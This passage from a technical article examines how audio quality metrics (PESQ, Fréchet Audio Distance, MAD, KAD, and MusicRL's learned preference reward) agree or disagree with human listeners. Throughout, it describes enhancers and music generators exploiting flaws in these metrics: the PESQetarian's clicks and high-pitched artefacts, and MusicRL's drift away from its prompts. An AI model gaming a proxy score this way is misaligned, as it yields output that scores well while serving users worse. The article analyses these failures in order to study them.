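The new level estimate closes one loophole, but the PESQetarian's high-pitched artefacts exploit some other weakness, which remains. In a further experiment, the researchers took six noisy clips, froze the first and last few hundred samples to rule out the click, and adjusted all the other samples directly, without a network, over 25,000 steps to raise their torch-pesq score. Average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. In an informal listen, the clips contained distortion, and some of the noise was louder than before.

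The score was calculated against the clean recording, and reproducing that recording would have earned the best possible score. The optimizer followed the score's gradient from its starting point and ended up elsewhere. For some clips, the real PESQ score began to fall again while the torch-pesq loss was still improving. These clips were overfitting to torch-pesq, an approximation of PESQ, which is itself a proxy for perceived quality, and both the PESQ score and the sound got worse.

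### PESQ in small doses

Developers can fairly reply that nobody trains on PESQ alone. The torch-pesq documentation reports that it gives poor results by itself and suggests adding an SI-SDR term. In practice, PESQ is a small term in a loss that mainly measures distance from the clean recording, and penalizing that distance should stop the network from adding clicks or whistles.

de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, put the reply to the test. They compared three versions of a diffusion-based enhancer, SB-SGMSE+, that differed in the weight on the PESQ term: 0, 0.0005 or 0.001. Twelve audio experts sat in a soundproof booth and chose the better-sounding clip in one pair after another, without knowing which version was which. Half the clips came from the test set that matched the training data. The others came from a harder set,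 with noise levels and recordings unlike those in training.

| PESQ weight | PESQ, familiar data | PESQ, unfamiliar data | SI-SDR, familiar data (dB) | Listeners' preference (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 19.4 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 2.26 | 13.2 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 2.32 | 7.7 | 0.095 |

The last column gives each version's strength in a Bradley–Terry model of the experts' choices. The strengths are the exponentials of the scores described earlier, rescaled to add up to one. One version's chance of beating another is therefore its strength divided by the sum of the two. The version without PESQ should beat the medium one 59% of the time and the high one 85%.

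The reply is partly right. With a medium weight, the result was nothing like the PESQetarian, and on familiar data the experts found it about as good as the version without PESQ. But listeners did not prefer it, even though its PESQ score had risen by 0.65 points, a gain that would normally justify a paper. The high weight added another 0.17 points but clearly reduced quality. On unfamiliar data, the version without PESQ had a win rate roughly 15 percentage points higher than on familiar data. A developer who had tuned the weight by ear on the familiar set could easily have missed the harm to quality.

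The second system in the study, SEMamba, used a different kind of PESQ loss, in which a second network learns to predict PESQ during training and the enhancer learns to raise the predicted score. Adding this loss raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on familiar data but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on unfamiliar data. Listeners again preferred the version trained without it, by a margin that chance would produce about 3% of the time.

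The likely cause is that the predictor was trained on the same limited recordings as the enhancer. Its estimates were less than 0.1 below the true PESQ scores on familiar data, but about 0.4 below on unfamiliar data. Torcoli and colleagues describe a related method, PESQNet, that alternates between training the enhancer and the predictor to keep this error small. This may well work, but even a perfect predictor would still estimate PESQ rather than human ratings.

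### One metric under several names

Many enhancement papers follow the usual advice to report several metrics, on the theory that a system can't exploit flaws in all of them. A popular evaluation script prints six, but PESQ is one of them and an ingredient in three others. Those three are composite scores called CSIG, CBAK and COVL, which predict how listeners would rate the speech itself, the background noise and the overall quality. Each composite is a weighted sum of simpler measures, with weights chosen to fit old listening tests. The remaining two metrics are a signal-to-noise ratio and an intelligibility measure.

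An ingredient affects comparisons only to the extent that it varies from clip to clip. de Oliveira and colleagues therefore calculated each ingredient's share of the variance in each composite, using the noisy and enhanced clips in their study. PESQ accounted for 59% of the variance in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL. These shares would change somewhat with other data, but a table that lists PESQ, the three composites and two other metrics in effect includes PESQ four times.

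Their own results show how misleading this can be. On familiar data, the medium PESQ weight improved PESQ and all three composites, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 10.2 to 7.6 decibels and the intelligibility measure from 0.88 to 0.87. Simply counting measures would therefore favour the medium weight by four to two. Adding POLQA would not have corrected that impression, because its average was highest for the medium weight on both datasets, although listeners leaned towards the version without PESQ. The PESQetarian's flaws had been easy to detect with POLQA, but POLQA may be less useful against subtler damage because its approach is so close to PESQ's.

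Metrics are more useful as checks on one another when they fail in different ways. The URGENT 2024 Challenge, a speech enhancement contest, compared 21 teams on 12 automatic measures and on MOS from listeners. *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Zhang, Saijo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team, T17, ranked first on DNSMOS but 18th on MOS and 22nd on PESQ, out of 23 entries that included the organisers' baseline and the unprocessed noisy speech. A speech recognizer got 41% of the words right in T17's output, against 62% in the unprocessed speech. DNSMOS doesn't use a clean recording for comparison, so it cannot distinguish clean speech with the wrong sounds from clean speech with the right ones. PESQ does use one, so it can, at least in principle. Conversely, the PESQetarian's artefacts raised its PESQ score but lowered its DNSMOS score.

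The error was in the opposite direction for team T11, which ranked 19th on PESQ but eighth with listeners. The contest's overall ranking, which combined the different kinds of measure, agreed well with listeners, with a rank correlation of 0.73. That ranking included the MOS results, which slightly inflates the correlation.

A panel made up entirely of learned predictors gives much weaker protection. In *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) compared six predictors with listeners on whether one enhancement system was better than another, worse, or tied. DNSMOS matched the listeners 31% of the time on one dataset and 53% on another. The best single predictor matched them 66% and 77% of the time. Averaging all six gave 41% and 80%, which is worse than the best single predictor on the first dataset and slightly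 better on the second. The figures for the first dataset are rough because it has only five systems, which make ten pairs.

Listeners' ratings need checking too. In the contest's 2025 edition, one system earned a respectable MOS of 3.34 despite scoring low on intelligibility and on the correctness of its speech sounds. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) says that its output resembled the language but was not actually the language. The listeners had no reference to compare it with, and some may not have been native speakers. The paper recommends using native listeners where possible and reporting a measure of intelligibility or speech-sound correctness alongside every MOS. Even if a reward model predicted such ratings perfectly, optimizing against it could produce speech that sounds fluent but makes no sense.

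### From a formula to a learned score

PESQ is strong evidence that agreement with listeners on ordinary recordings is not enough reason to trust a hand-built proxy. Its designers had telephone networks in mind when they chose which differences between signals it should ignore. A network can lower a call's volume or delay it, but it doesn't insert a single enormous sample, so in 2001 there was little reason to protect PESQ's level estimate against one. A speech enhancement model in training isn't limited to the changes a network makes, so it can output such a sample.

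The same basic failure occurs with learned reward models, but we can't infer its severity from PESQ. Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, studied enhancers whose only loss was a neural network trained to predict listeners' ratings, and found that the enhancers fooled the predictor by adding hallucinated sounds. Some of PESQ's problems arise because it was not designed to judge neural enhancers, and a model trained on ratings of enhanced speech may not make the same errors. Developers can also collect ratings of the artefacts that fool a learned model and retrain it, whereas PESQ stayed the same for years and researchers kept using the old version after the ITU corrected it.

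However, PESQ's code is short enough to read. de Oliveira and colleagues traced the click to the level estimate and the window, and could fix the level estimate by changing one line. A neural network has no such line to inspect, so a developer may know that a reward model is wrong about one clip without knowing which others it is wrong about.

Retraining also has limits. Kusunoki and colleagues adapted a predictor called Distill-MOS with 300 rated clips from their first dataset. Its agreement with listeners rose from 49% to 99% when the clips included the speakers and systems it would later score, but fell to 44% when both were new. Another predictor, SCOREQ, improved from 66% to 86% with new speakers and systems, so whether adaptation carries over to new systems depends on the predictor. This matters when an enhancer is trained against the predictor, because each update makes the enhancer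 a new system.

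## Fréchet Audio Distance and listeners' choices in generated music

PESQ compares a processed recording with a clean version of the same sentence. A song generated from a text prompt has no clean version, so music researchers usually compare a whole set of generated clips with a collection of real music. They most often use the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), where a lower number should mean better music. FAD's agreement with listeners ranges from good to almost none, depending on how researchers set it up.

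### How the distance works

A neural network first turns every clip, real or generated, into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its sound. Each set of clips then forms a cloud of points, and the next step fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to each cloud. FAD is the distance between the two Gaussians:

FAD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average embeddings of the real and generated clips, and the first term is the squared distance between them. Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariance matrices, which show how much each number in the embedding varies across clips and which numbers vary together. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal.

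If an embedding had only one number, the FAD formula would reduce to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real clips average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the generated clips average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6. FAD is then 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The 0.16 is a penalty because the generated clips vary less than the real ones, and it applies however good each generated clip is.

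Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues introduced the measure (FAD) in *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) to evaluate music enhancement, which tries to make a poor recording sound like a studio one. Their embeddings came from VGGish, a network trained to label YouTube videos, which converts each second of sound into 128 numbers. To test FAD, they damaged clips in 21 ways and asked 20 raters which of two versions of the same five seconds sounded more like a studio recording. After 69,300 comparisons, FAD's correlation with the raters' ranking was 0.52, compared with 0.39 for the usual signal-to-distortion ratio and close to zero for two simpler measures.

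A metric with a correlation of 0.52 can still make large errors. Filtering out most of the sound above 1,500 Hz gave a FAD of 2.39 and speeding the music up gave 0.82, a better score, yet raters much preferred the filtered version. Kilgour and colleagues also pointed out that a network working on one-second windows cannot detect changes over the course of a song. They suspected that FAD would be useful for audio generation but did not test this. Developers of music generators adopted it anyway, and Modrzejewski and colleagues describe it as the default automatic metric for most of the period since 2023.

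### Settings that change the answer

Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, divide the design of a metric like FAD into three choices: the reference set of real music, the embedding, and the divergence, the formula that compares the generated music with the reference set. The original FAD fixes the embedding and the divergence but leaves the reference set open.

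Many papers use MusicCaps, a collection of ten-second YouTube excerpts with expert captions. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read the captions and found that 39% described a poor recording and 1% a very good one. Most of the others did not mention recording quality. A generator can therefore lower its FAD by imitating bad recordings. Gui and colleagues proposed using FMA-Pop instead, a set of 4,230 popular songs from many genres. They also tried a smaller studio-quality set of mostly pop and rock. With one of the embeddings, the five MusicCaps excerpts closest to that set were all pop or rock, while the five closest to FMA-Pop included jazz and Latin music.

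A cleaner reference set does not always bring FAD closer to listeners' ratings. *InvFlowFD* (2026), which proposes a rival metric, tested FAD against eight raters on small cut-and-paste edits to real music. FAD's correlation with the raters was 0.43 with MusicCaps as the reference and −0.87 with FMA-Pop. With FMA-Pop, the supposedly better reference set, FAD ranked the edits in nearly the reverse of the raters' order.

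The embedding matters at least as much. When Gui and colleagues combined VGGish with MusicCaps, four of the five excerpts with the worst scores were bagpipe music. Sound classifiers recognise bagpipes unusually easily, which may place them far from everything else in the embedding. In a listening test with ten people, VGGish scores correlated poorly with ratings of both recording quality and musical quality. Versions of CLAP, a network trained to match sounds with their captions, gave the best results.

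Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, traced such differences to what each network was trained to do. Whisper, a speech recognizer, has to ignore noise and follow the order of sounds. FAD computed with Whisper was the most sensitive version to shuffled audio and the least sensitive to noise, filtering and echo. With EnCodec, an audio codec, FAD was highly sensitive to noise and hardly at all to shuffling. With VGGish, it was nine times as sensitive as with Whisper to a one-semitone rise in pitch, which few listeners would mind. Jeong used speech and everyday sounds and no human raters, so the experiment shows which changes affect each version of FAD but not how much those changes matter in music.

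The number of generated clips also changes the score. The average of N clips differs from the generator's true average, and the formula squares this error, so it raises FAD. If the embedding has 128 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, the error adds 128/N to the first term. That is 1.28 for 100 clips and 0.64 for 200, even if the generator is perfect. Developers can therefore lower their FAD by generating more clips. Gui and colleagues found that the bias shrinks at different rates for different generators, so using the same N for all of them doesn't make the comparison fair. To correct for this, they compute FAD at several sample sizes, fit a line, and extrapolate to an infinite number of clips. Kilgour and colleagues found 100 five-second clips too few for a stable score, 300 usable, and about 5,000 ideal.

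### Making music worse on purpose

Huang and colleagues wanted to compare many combinations of embedding and divergence without asking listeners about each one. They produced sets of clips whose order of quality they already knew, because they had made each set worse than the one before. There were four series of eleven sets, most with 5,000 clips per set:

- For fidelity, they added more and more noise to real songs.
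- For musicality, they took digital scores, moved a growing share of the notes in pitch and time, and had a synthesizer play the result.
- For context, they let a music generator see less and less of what it had already produced, which makes the music lose its thread.
- For diversity, they generated 5,000 clips from fewer and fewer prompts, down to a single one.

They evaluated each metric with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 when as many pairs are right as wrong, and −1 for a fully reversed ranking.

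These tests led to the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), which uses the divergence from MAUVE, a metric for generated text. MAD takes embeddings of the clips from MERT, a network trained on music without human labels, and groups similar clips into clusters. It then compares how the two sets of clips are distributed across the clusters. Unlike FAD, MAD does not assume that the embeddings of each set follow a Gaussian distribution.

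| Series | FAD with VGGish | FAD with CLAP | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Musicality | −0.69 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Context | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Diversity | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Standard FAD handled noise perfectly, but on musicality it scored the set with more wrong notes as better in about five out of six pairs. The earlier tests by Kilgour and colleagues and by Gui and colleagues could not have revealed this weakness, because they applied noise, filtering, echo or pitch changes to whole recordings rather than altering individual notes. Wrong notes sound as clean as right ones when synthesized, and training a network to label videos does little to make it distinguish them.

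Tests like these are attractive when ratings are scarce because they require no listening time. But they can only cover faults that someone has thought of, and they don't show how much listeners care about each one. Huang and colleagues also picked the best layer and averaging method for each combination on these same four series, which inflates all the scores. The researchers treat the series as training data for choosing a metric and listeners' choices as the test.

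### Seven systems make 21 pairs

MusicPrefs, the dataset built for that test, contains 2,520 comparisons among seven open music generators: three sizes of MusicGen, plus MusicLDM, Stable Audio Open, AudioLDM 2 and the first Riffusion. Nine screened crowdworkers listened to pairs of clips made from the same prompt, without seeing the prompt, and said which clip had better fidelity and which was more musical. They could call a tie on either question, and the analysis dropped the ties. At 40 cents a pair, the comparisons cost about $1,000 in wages.

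A Bradley–Terry model converted the listeners' choices into one ranking of the seven systems. That ranking had a rank correlation of 0.14 with FAD, using either VGGish or CLAP embeddings, and 0.62 with MAD. MAD therefore agreed with listeners much more closely than CLAP-based FAD did, although the two had tied at 0.84 on the synthetic series. The CLAP settings may have differed between the two tests.

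Seven systems make 21 pairs. A correlation of 0.14 means that FAD ranked 12 pairs in the same order as listeners did and 9 in the opposite order. MAD ranked 17 in the same order and 4 in the opposite order. If the seven systems were ranked at random, a correlation at least as far from zero as MAD's would occur about 7% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the result statistically significant, but 7% is above the usual 5% threshold.

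The pairs are also less independent than their number suggests. All nine of FAD's errors come from placing the three MusicGen models, which listeners liked best overall, below MusicLDM, Stable Audio Open and AudioLDM 2. All four of MAD's errors come from placing Stable Audio Open first, when listeners ranked it fifth. If the study had included only the largest MusicGen model, FAD would have got three of the ten pairs wrong and MAD two. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that MAD is the better metric, though it may well be.

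The listeners' ranking is uncertain too. According to the fitted strengths, Stable Audio Open would beat AudioLDM 2 only 51% of the time, so their order could easily change with new raters. The same people's rankings for fidelity and musicality correlate at only 0.52, so a metric that matched one ranking perfectly would match the other only moderately.

Because FAD scores whole sets of clips, the listeners' 2,520 comparisons provide only one ranking of seven systems to test it against. More comparisons of the same systems would make that ranking more reliable, but would not add any pairs of systems to test FAD on. A metric that scores single clips could have been tested on each comparison, apart from ties.

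### Twelve systems and a better result

In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, known as AIME after its dataset. They generated 6,000 ten-second clips with 12 systems, including the commercial services Suno and Udio, and collected 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people. Half of the questions were about which clip the listener preferred, and the other half were about which clip better matched a set of tags, such as a genre and an instrument. Listeners could not declare a tie.

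The table counts the pairs of systems that each version of FAD ranked in the same order as listeners did. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, but listeners rated two of the systems equal, which leaves 65.

| Embedding used for FAD | All 65 pairs | 30 pairs with Suno or Udio | 35 other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP trained on music and other audio | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| CLAP trained on general audio | 51 | 27 | 24 |
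| PANN, a sound classifier | 47 | 30 | 17 |
| VGGish | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| EnCodec | 42 | 19 | 23 |

The music version of CLAP agreed well with listeners, with a rank correlation of about 0.72. VGGish ranked the listeners' favourite, Suno v3.5, seventh, and ranked a version of AudioLDM 2 fourth that listeners had placed eleventh. PANN ordered every pair that included a commercial system correctly but did no better than chance on the remaining pairs. A respectable overall correlation can therefore come entirely from separating the few systems that are far ahead from the rest, which is little help to a developer comparing two similar systems.

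AIME's results are hard to reconcile with those of MusicPrefs, where FAD with CLAP ordered only 12 of 21 pairs correctly. AIME covers a wider range of quality, which makes ranking easier, and the two studies used different prompts and reference music. Listeners in the two studies also disagreed. Riffusion and the medium-sized MusicGen were level in AIME, but the fitted strengths in MusicPrefs imply that MusicGen would beat Riffusion 63% of the time.

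In AIME, listeners preferred Suno v3, Suno v3.5 and Udio to the real recordings in the reference collection. Whatever embedding is used, FAD is lowest when the generated music is statistically identical to the reference, so it cannot score music as better than the reference. The human recording in a MUSHRA test sets the same limit for synthetic voices.

For the tag questions, Grötschla and colleagues tested the CLAP score, the standard measure of whether a clip matches its prompt. CLAP places sounds and texts in one embedding space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the clip's embedding and the prompt's, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Versions of CLAP trained on music agreed best with listeners about which systems followed the tags. The score does not measure whether the music is good. In MusicPrefs, where raters never saw the prompts,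 its correlation with their choices was 0.10, a low correlation that Huang and colleagues had expected. Unlike FAD, the CLAP score can be computed for a single clip and needs no reference set.

### Replacing the Gaussian

In *KAD*, Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025) kept the embeddings but changed the divergence. Their Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) gives every pair of clips a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. The score is the average similarity among real clips plus the average among generated clips, minus twice the average between the two groups, all multiplied by 1,000. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. KAD does not assume that the embeddings follow a bell curve, and it has no sample-size bias, although its scores vary more when there are few clips. With large embeddings,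 it can run about a thousand times faster than FAD.

Chung and colleagues tested KAD on ratings from a 2023 contest for generated sound effects, such as dog barks and footsteps. With the best embedding, KAD's rank correlation with listeners' ratings across nine systems reached 0.93, against 0.80 for FAD. Nine systems are again very few, and moving one system by four places in a perfect ranking lowers this type of correlation to 0.83.

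In *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* (2026), Jeong analysed the same ratings and got the opposite result. FAD again scored 0.80, but KAD scored only 0.73 with the embedding that Chung and colleagues had favoured and 0.48 with a closely related one. KAD fell further behind when Jeong scored the seven types of sound separately. Part of the difference comes from σ. The KAD paper says to set it from the reference clips, but according to Jeong the released code uses the generated ones. Jeong was promoting a competing metric, but checked that the KAD calculation matched the released code, and attributes the rest of the gap to differences in data or preprocessing.

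The contest's organisers had reported a much lower figure for FAD. In *Foley Sound Synthesis at the DCASE 2023 Challenge* (2023), the FAD ranking had a correlation of 0.238 with the final ranking by listeners, which also took account of variety and how well sounds fitted their category. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (2024) explains that the systems that reached the listeners were those with the best FAD scores. Selecting finalists by FAD leaves less variation among them for FAD to explain.

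These results suggest that the embedding deserves more attention than the divergence. In Jeong's experiments, replacing only the Gaussian changed the scores less than adjusting the embedding did. With EnCodec embeddings, every divergence correlated with listeners at between −0.21 and 0.07. For music, Huang and colleagues found that the divergence behind KAD averaged 0.34 on the synthetic series with MERT embeddings and 0.90 with MusicGen embeddings.

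### Choosing between two clips

None of these distances can be used directly to judge which of two clips is better, because each measures a whole set of clips, and the effect of one clip on the score depends on the others. If a generator has produced too little jazz, adding a mediocre jazz clip may lower its FAD more than adding an excellent pop song would.

FAD also ignores which output belongs to which input. *PHALAR* (2026), a study of whether separate instrument tracks fit together, notes that FAD compares the distributions of generated and real tracks. Suppose a system writes a bass line for each of 1,000 songs, and someone shuffles the bass lines among the songs. Nearly every song would sound wrong, but the FAD would stay the same because the set of bass lines hasn't changed.

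A rare fault barely changes the average, even though a user who receives an affected clip hears the whole fault. If 5% of clips share a fault that moves them a distance L from the centre of the cloud, the average moves by 0.05L, and the first term of FAD grows by only 0.0025L². Averaging each clip's squared distance would give 0.05L², 20 times as much. Jeong proves a more general version of this for FAD and found that KAD could not distinguish such contamination from noise when it affected 5% of clips or fewer.

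Gui and colleagues computed FAD for individual songs by treating the short windows within one song as the set to compare with the reference music. With suitable embeddings and reference music, these per-song scores correlated meaningfully with ratings. The score measures how typical a song is of the reference collection, so it is useful for finding distorted or non-musical clips. It is riskier for choosing between two competent songs, because the more original one may score worse.

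Set-level distances can still show that a new version of a generator has become noisier, provided the reference set, embedding and number of clips stay the same. They can also reveal that a generator keeps producing nearly the same piece, which listeners who hear two clips at a time would probably miss. The size of a difference is harder to interpret. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that a statistically significant change in such a distance may not be audible. A small difference can also favor the system that listeners like less. In MusicPrefs, MusicLDM's FAD was better than the largest MusicGen's by 0.11, while the worst system trailed by more than 2, yet the fitted strengths imply that listeners would choose MusicGen two times in three.

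Developers can also train a generator to lower a Fréchet distance over whole batches of clips. Jeong warns that doing this with a single embedding may confine the generator to narrow patterns of pitch and timing and penalise variation that listeners accept. This prediction is based on the pitch and tempo experiments, which included no trained generator, but PESQ gives good reason to take it seriously.

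Best-of-N selection and most preference training need a score for each clip. The listeners' choices are more useful for this than the distances, even though they were collected to test those distances. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) reuses both datasets, MusicPrefs and AIME, to test clip-level predictors, and other researchers train reward models on them. The clips that listeners compared total about 20 hours of audio in MusicPrefs and less than four in AIME.

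## MusicRL and 300,000 user choices

Paid listeners supplied the comparisons in MusicPrefs and AIME. Google instead collected choices from users of a public website where its text-to-music generator, MusicLM, turned written prompts into short clips. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a reward model on 300,000 of these choices and used it to retrain MusicLM, the first large use of human feedback in music generation. The reward model matched a user's choice only 60% of the time, yet listeners clearly preferred the retrained generator.

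### Three rewards

MusicLM generates music much as a chatbot generates text, by predicting one token after another, but its tokens represent short stretches of sound. Cideron and colleagues fine-tuned it using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which required prompts and a way to score the output, but no new recordings. They built three scores, for match to the text, acoustic quality and user preference.

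The text score works like the CLAP score but uses embeddings from MuLan, another network trained on music and text. MuLan's training clips were ten seconds long, while the retrained generator makes 30-second clips, so the researchers score three segments of each clip and average the results.

The quality score comes from a mean opinion score (MOS) predictor. Its training data included both human-made music and MusicLM's output, and three raters scored each 20-second clip from 1 to 5. They judged only the sound, such as whether the clip sounded like a professional recording, and not whether the music was good.

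The preference score comes from the website's users. The site produced two 20-second clips for each prompt, and the user could award a trophy to one of them. Cideron and colleagues kept a choice only if the user had listened to both clips. They gave users no instructions because they wanted to capture each user's overall taste. Herremans and Roy, however, write that users judged overall quality, musical coherence and match to the text.

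Because the trophy was optional, the data contain nothing from users who heard no difference or disliked both clips. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a later, open platform where users can also answer "tie" or "both are bad". They must play each clip for at least four seconds before voting, and the platform records how long they listen.

The preference model takes the prompt and the clip's audio tokens as input and outputs one number, learned through the Bradley–Terry model. Cideron and colleagues trained it on 285,000 choices and tested it on the other 15,000. In early experiments, a network that started from random weights did no better than chance. One that started from MusicLM's weights reached 60% accuracy. Its training used each choice only about once, in 10,000 steps of 32 pairs. The users' choices were apparently enough to teach a network which music people like only if it had already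 learned what music sounds like.

### Was 60% the limit?

Members of the research team listened to 156 of the pairs and made their own choices, which also matched the users' choices 60% of the time. Cideron and colleagues call this comparable to the model's accuracy and attribute it to the subjectivity of music. They note that the equivalent agreement for text summaries in an OpenAI dataset was 73–77%.

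It is tempting to go further and conclude that the model was as good as it could be, since people did no better. The evidence doesn't support this. With 156 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true agreement could be anywhere from 52% to 68%. (The model's own figure has a margin of less than one point.)

The larger problem is that a model could predict a user's choice better than another person can. Suppose most listeners would prefer clip A, but a minority would prefer clip B. A mismatch can arise because the team member or the user is in that minority. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would be wrong only when the user was in the minority.

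In the simplest case, each rater picks the majority's favourite with the same probability q, whatever the pair. Two raters agree if both pick it or if neither does:

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 0.6, then q = (1 + √0.2)/2, or about 0.72. A perfect predictor of the majority would match a single user's choice 72% of the time, well above the model's 60%. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, applies a three-option version of this formula to its own raters.

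The calculation assumes that raters choose independently, that the team's tastes resemble the users', and that opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair. The last assumption is the least realistic, because people agree more readily about a good clip and a bad one than about two similar clips. The simulated raters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise make more mistakes the closer the two options are. The table shows how the best possible accuracy changes with the level of agreement and the split of opinion.

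| Agreement between raters | How opinion divides | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Every pair splits 72 to 28 | 72% |
| 60% | Half the pairs split 82 to 18, half split evenly | 66% |
| 60% | A fifth of the pairs are unanimous, the rest split evenly | 60% |
| 52% | Every pair splits 60 to 40 | 60% |
| 68% | Every pair splits 80 to 20 | 80% |

If agreement really is 60%, the ceiling lies between 60% and 72%. It would be 60% only if listeners were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on all the others, which seems unlikely for music. The model probably had room to improve, but perhaps not much.

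Differences between the team and the users could raise or lower the ceiling. If the team had unusual tastes, users would agree with one another more often than with the team, and the ceiling would be higher. It would be lower if users agreed with one another less often than with the team, which could happen if the team listened more carefully than people trying out a website.

Collecting several votes on each pair gives a more direct estimate, but Google's website showed each pair only to the user who had entered the prompt. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic-design comparisons, five raters judged each pair, and on average 74.1% of them sided with the majority. A model can exceed that figure by picking the popular option more consistently than a typical rater does. The figure also overstates agreement, because five votes always produce a majority of at least three, and raters choosing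 at random would still have averaged 69%.

The closest later test in music is in TuneJury, by Kim and colleagues. Two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing the public's votes. One matched the votes on 19 pairs (63%) and the other on 21 (70%), and they agreed with each other on 26. Their reward model scored 71.9% on the full set of 1,340 pairs. Thirty pairs are too few to establish a ceiling, but the result fits the argument that a model can predict votes better than a single person can.

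### What drove the choices

Cideron and colleagues used the preference model to investigate what users had been listening for. Its accuracy hardly changed when they retrained it without the prompts. They also tried predicting choices from the other two scores instead. Users preferred the clip with the higher MuLan score 51.6% of the time and the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time. With 15,000 pairs, both figures are reliably above chance, but neither score predicts choices well. Huang and colleagues report that raters in MusicPrefs picked the second clip in 52.4% of their decisions about musicality, so clip order predicted those decisions better than the MuLan score predicted choices in MusicRL.

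Cideron and colleagues conclude that match to the text was not a main reason for users' choices. This is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks because both clips came from the same generator and the same prompt, and MusicLM itself uses MuLan embeddings to follow the prompt. The two clips may therefore have matched the text about equally well, giving users little reason to choose one over the other on that basis.

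Ma and colleagues tested how well their own reward model's predictions of musicality and text match explained votes from Music Arena, where the clips come from different systems. Picking the clip with the higher predicted musicality matched the votes well, and adding predicted text match brought no improvement. This supports the original conclusion, though a poor predictor of text match would produce the same result.

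Shortening the clips to three to five seconds lowered the MusicRL preference model's accuracy from 60% to 56%. Cideron and colleagues reason that a few seconds are enough to hear whether a recording is clean, so the loss must come from musical qualities that take longer to appear. That is a fair inference about the four lost points, but the model still scored six points above chance, compared with ten before, so most of what it had learned to recognise was audible within a few seconds. That could include the choice of instruments or the singer's voice as well as recording quality.

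### Training on the scores

Cideron and colleagues made three new versions of the generator. They trained MusicRL-R on the text and quality scores together, and MusicRL-U on the preference score alone. They made MusicRL-RU by training MusicRL-R further on the preference score.

The researchers compared the versions using clips generated for 101 prompts, from Gregorian chant to reggaeton. Three raters judged each pair of clips, giving 303 judgements for each pair of versions. Each rater had at least six years' experience of listening to varied music and scored both clips from 1 to 5. The win rate is the share of judgements that a version won, excluding ties.

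| Generator | Trained on | MuLan score | Quality score | Raters' average | Win rate over MusicLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | No reward | 0.58 | 3.5 | 3.07 | |
| MusicRL-R | Text and quality | 0.71 | 4.4 | 3.54 | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | User preference | 0.55 | 4.0 | 3.54 | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | Text and quality, then user preference | Slightly below R | Slightly above R | 3.82 | 87% |

Leaving out ties makes the margins look larger. MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%, which gives it a win rate of 83% when ties are excluded. Counting each tie as half a win, as Kim and colleagues do, would lower that to 76%, still a clear win.

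The users' choices added something the other two scores had missed. MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R in 66% of their untied comparisons, after only 1,000 more training steps. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers had trained MusicRL-R for 20,000 steps and judged the version from step 10,000 to be the best. However, raters found MusicRL-U, trained on the 300,000 choices alone, only about as good as MusicRL-R, trained on the two simpler scores.

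### Over-optimization within 2,000 steps

The preference score was the easiest of the three to over-optimize. Cideron and colleagues report that over-optimizing it took fewer than 2,000 training steps, while optimizing the text and quality scores took about 10,000. As training on the preference score continued, the MuLan score could fall drastically, meaning the music no longer matched its prompts. They therefore trained on the preference score last, and only briefly. Training on all three scores at once gave worse results.

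The quality score had a similar problem. After the generator had trained on that score alone for 10,000 steps, the preference model began to rate its music lower. A drop in either score could therefore be a sign of too much training on the other. The researchers chose which version of each generator to keep by looking at the scores and listening to the music. For MusicRL-U, they kept the version from step 2,000, although training ran to 5,000. The 74% win rate therefore depended on people's choice of version as well as on the reward model. Raters didn't judge the later versions, so there is no data on how fast listeners' approval fell.

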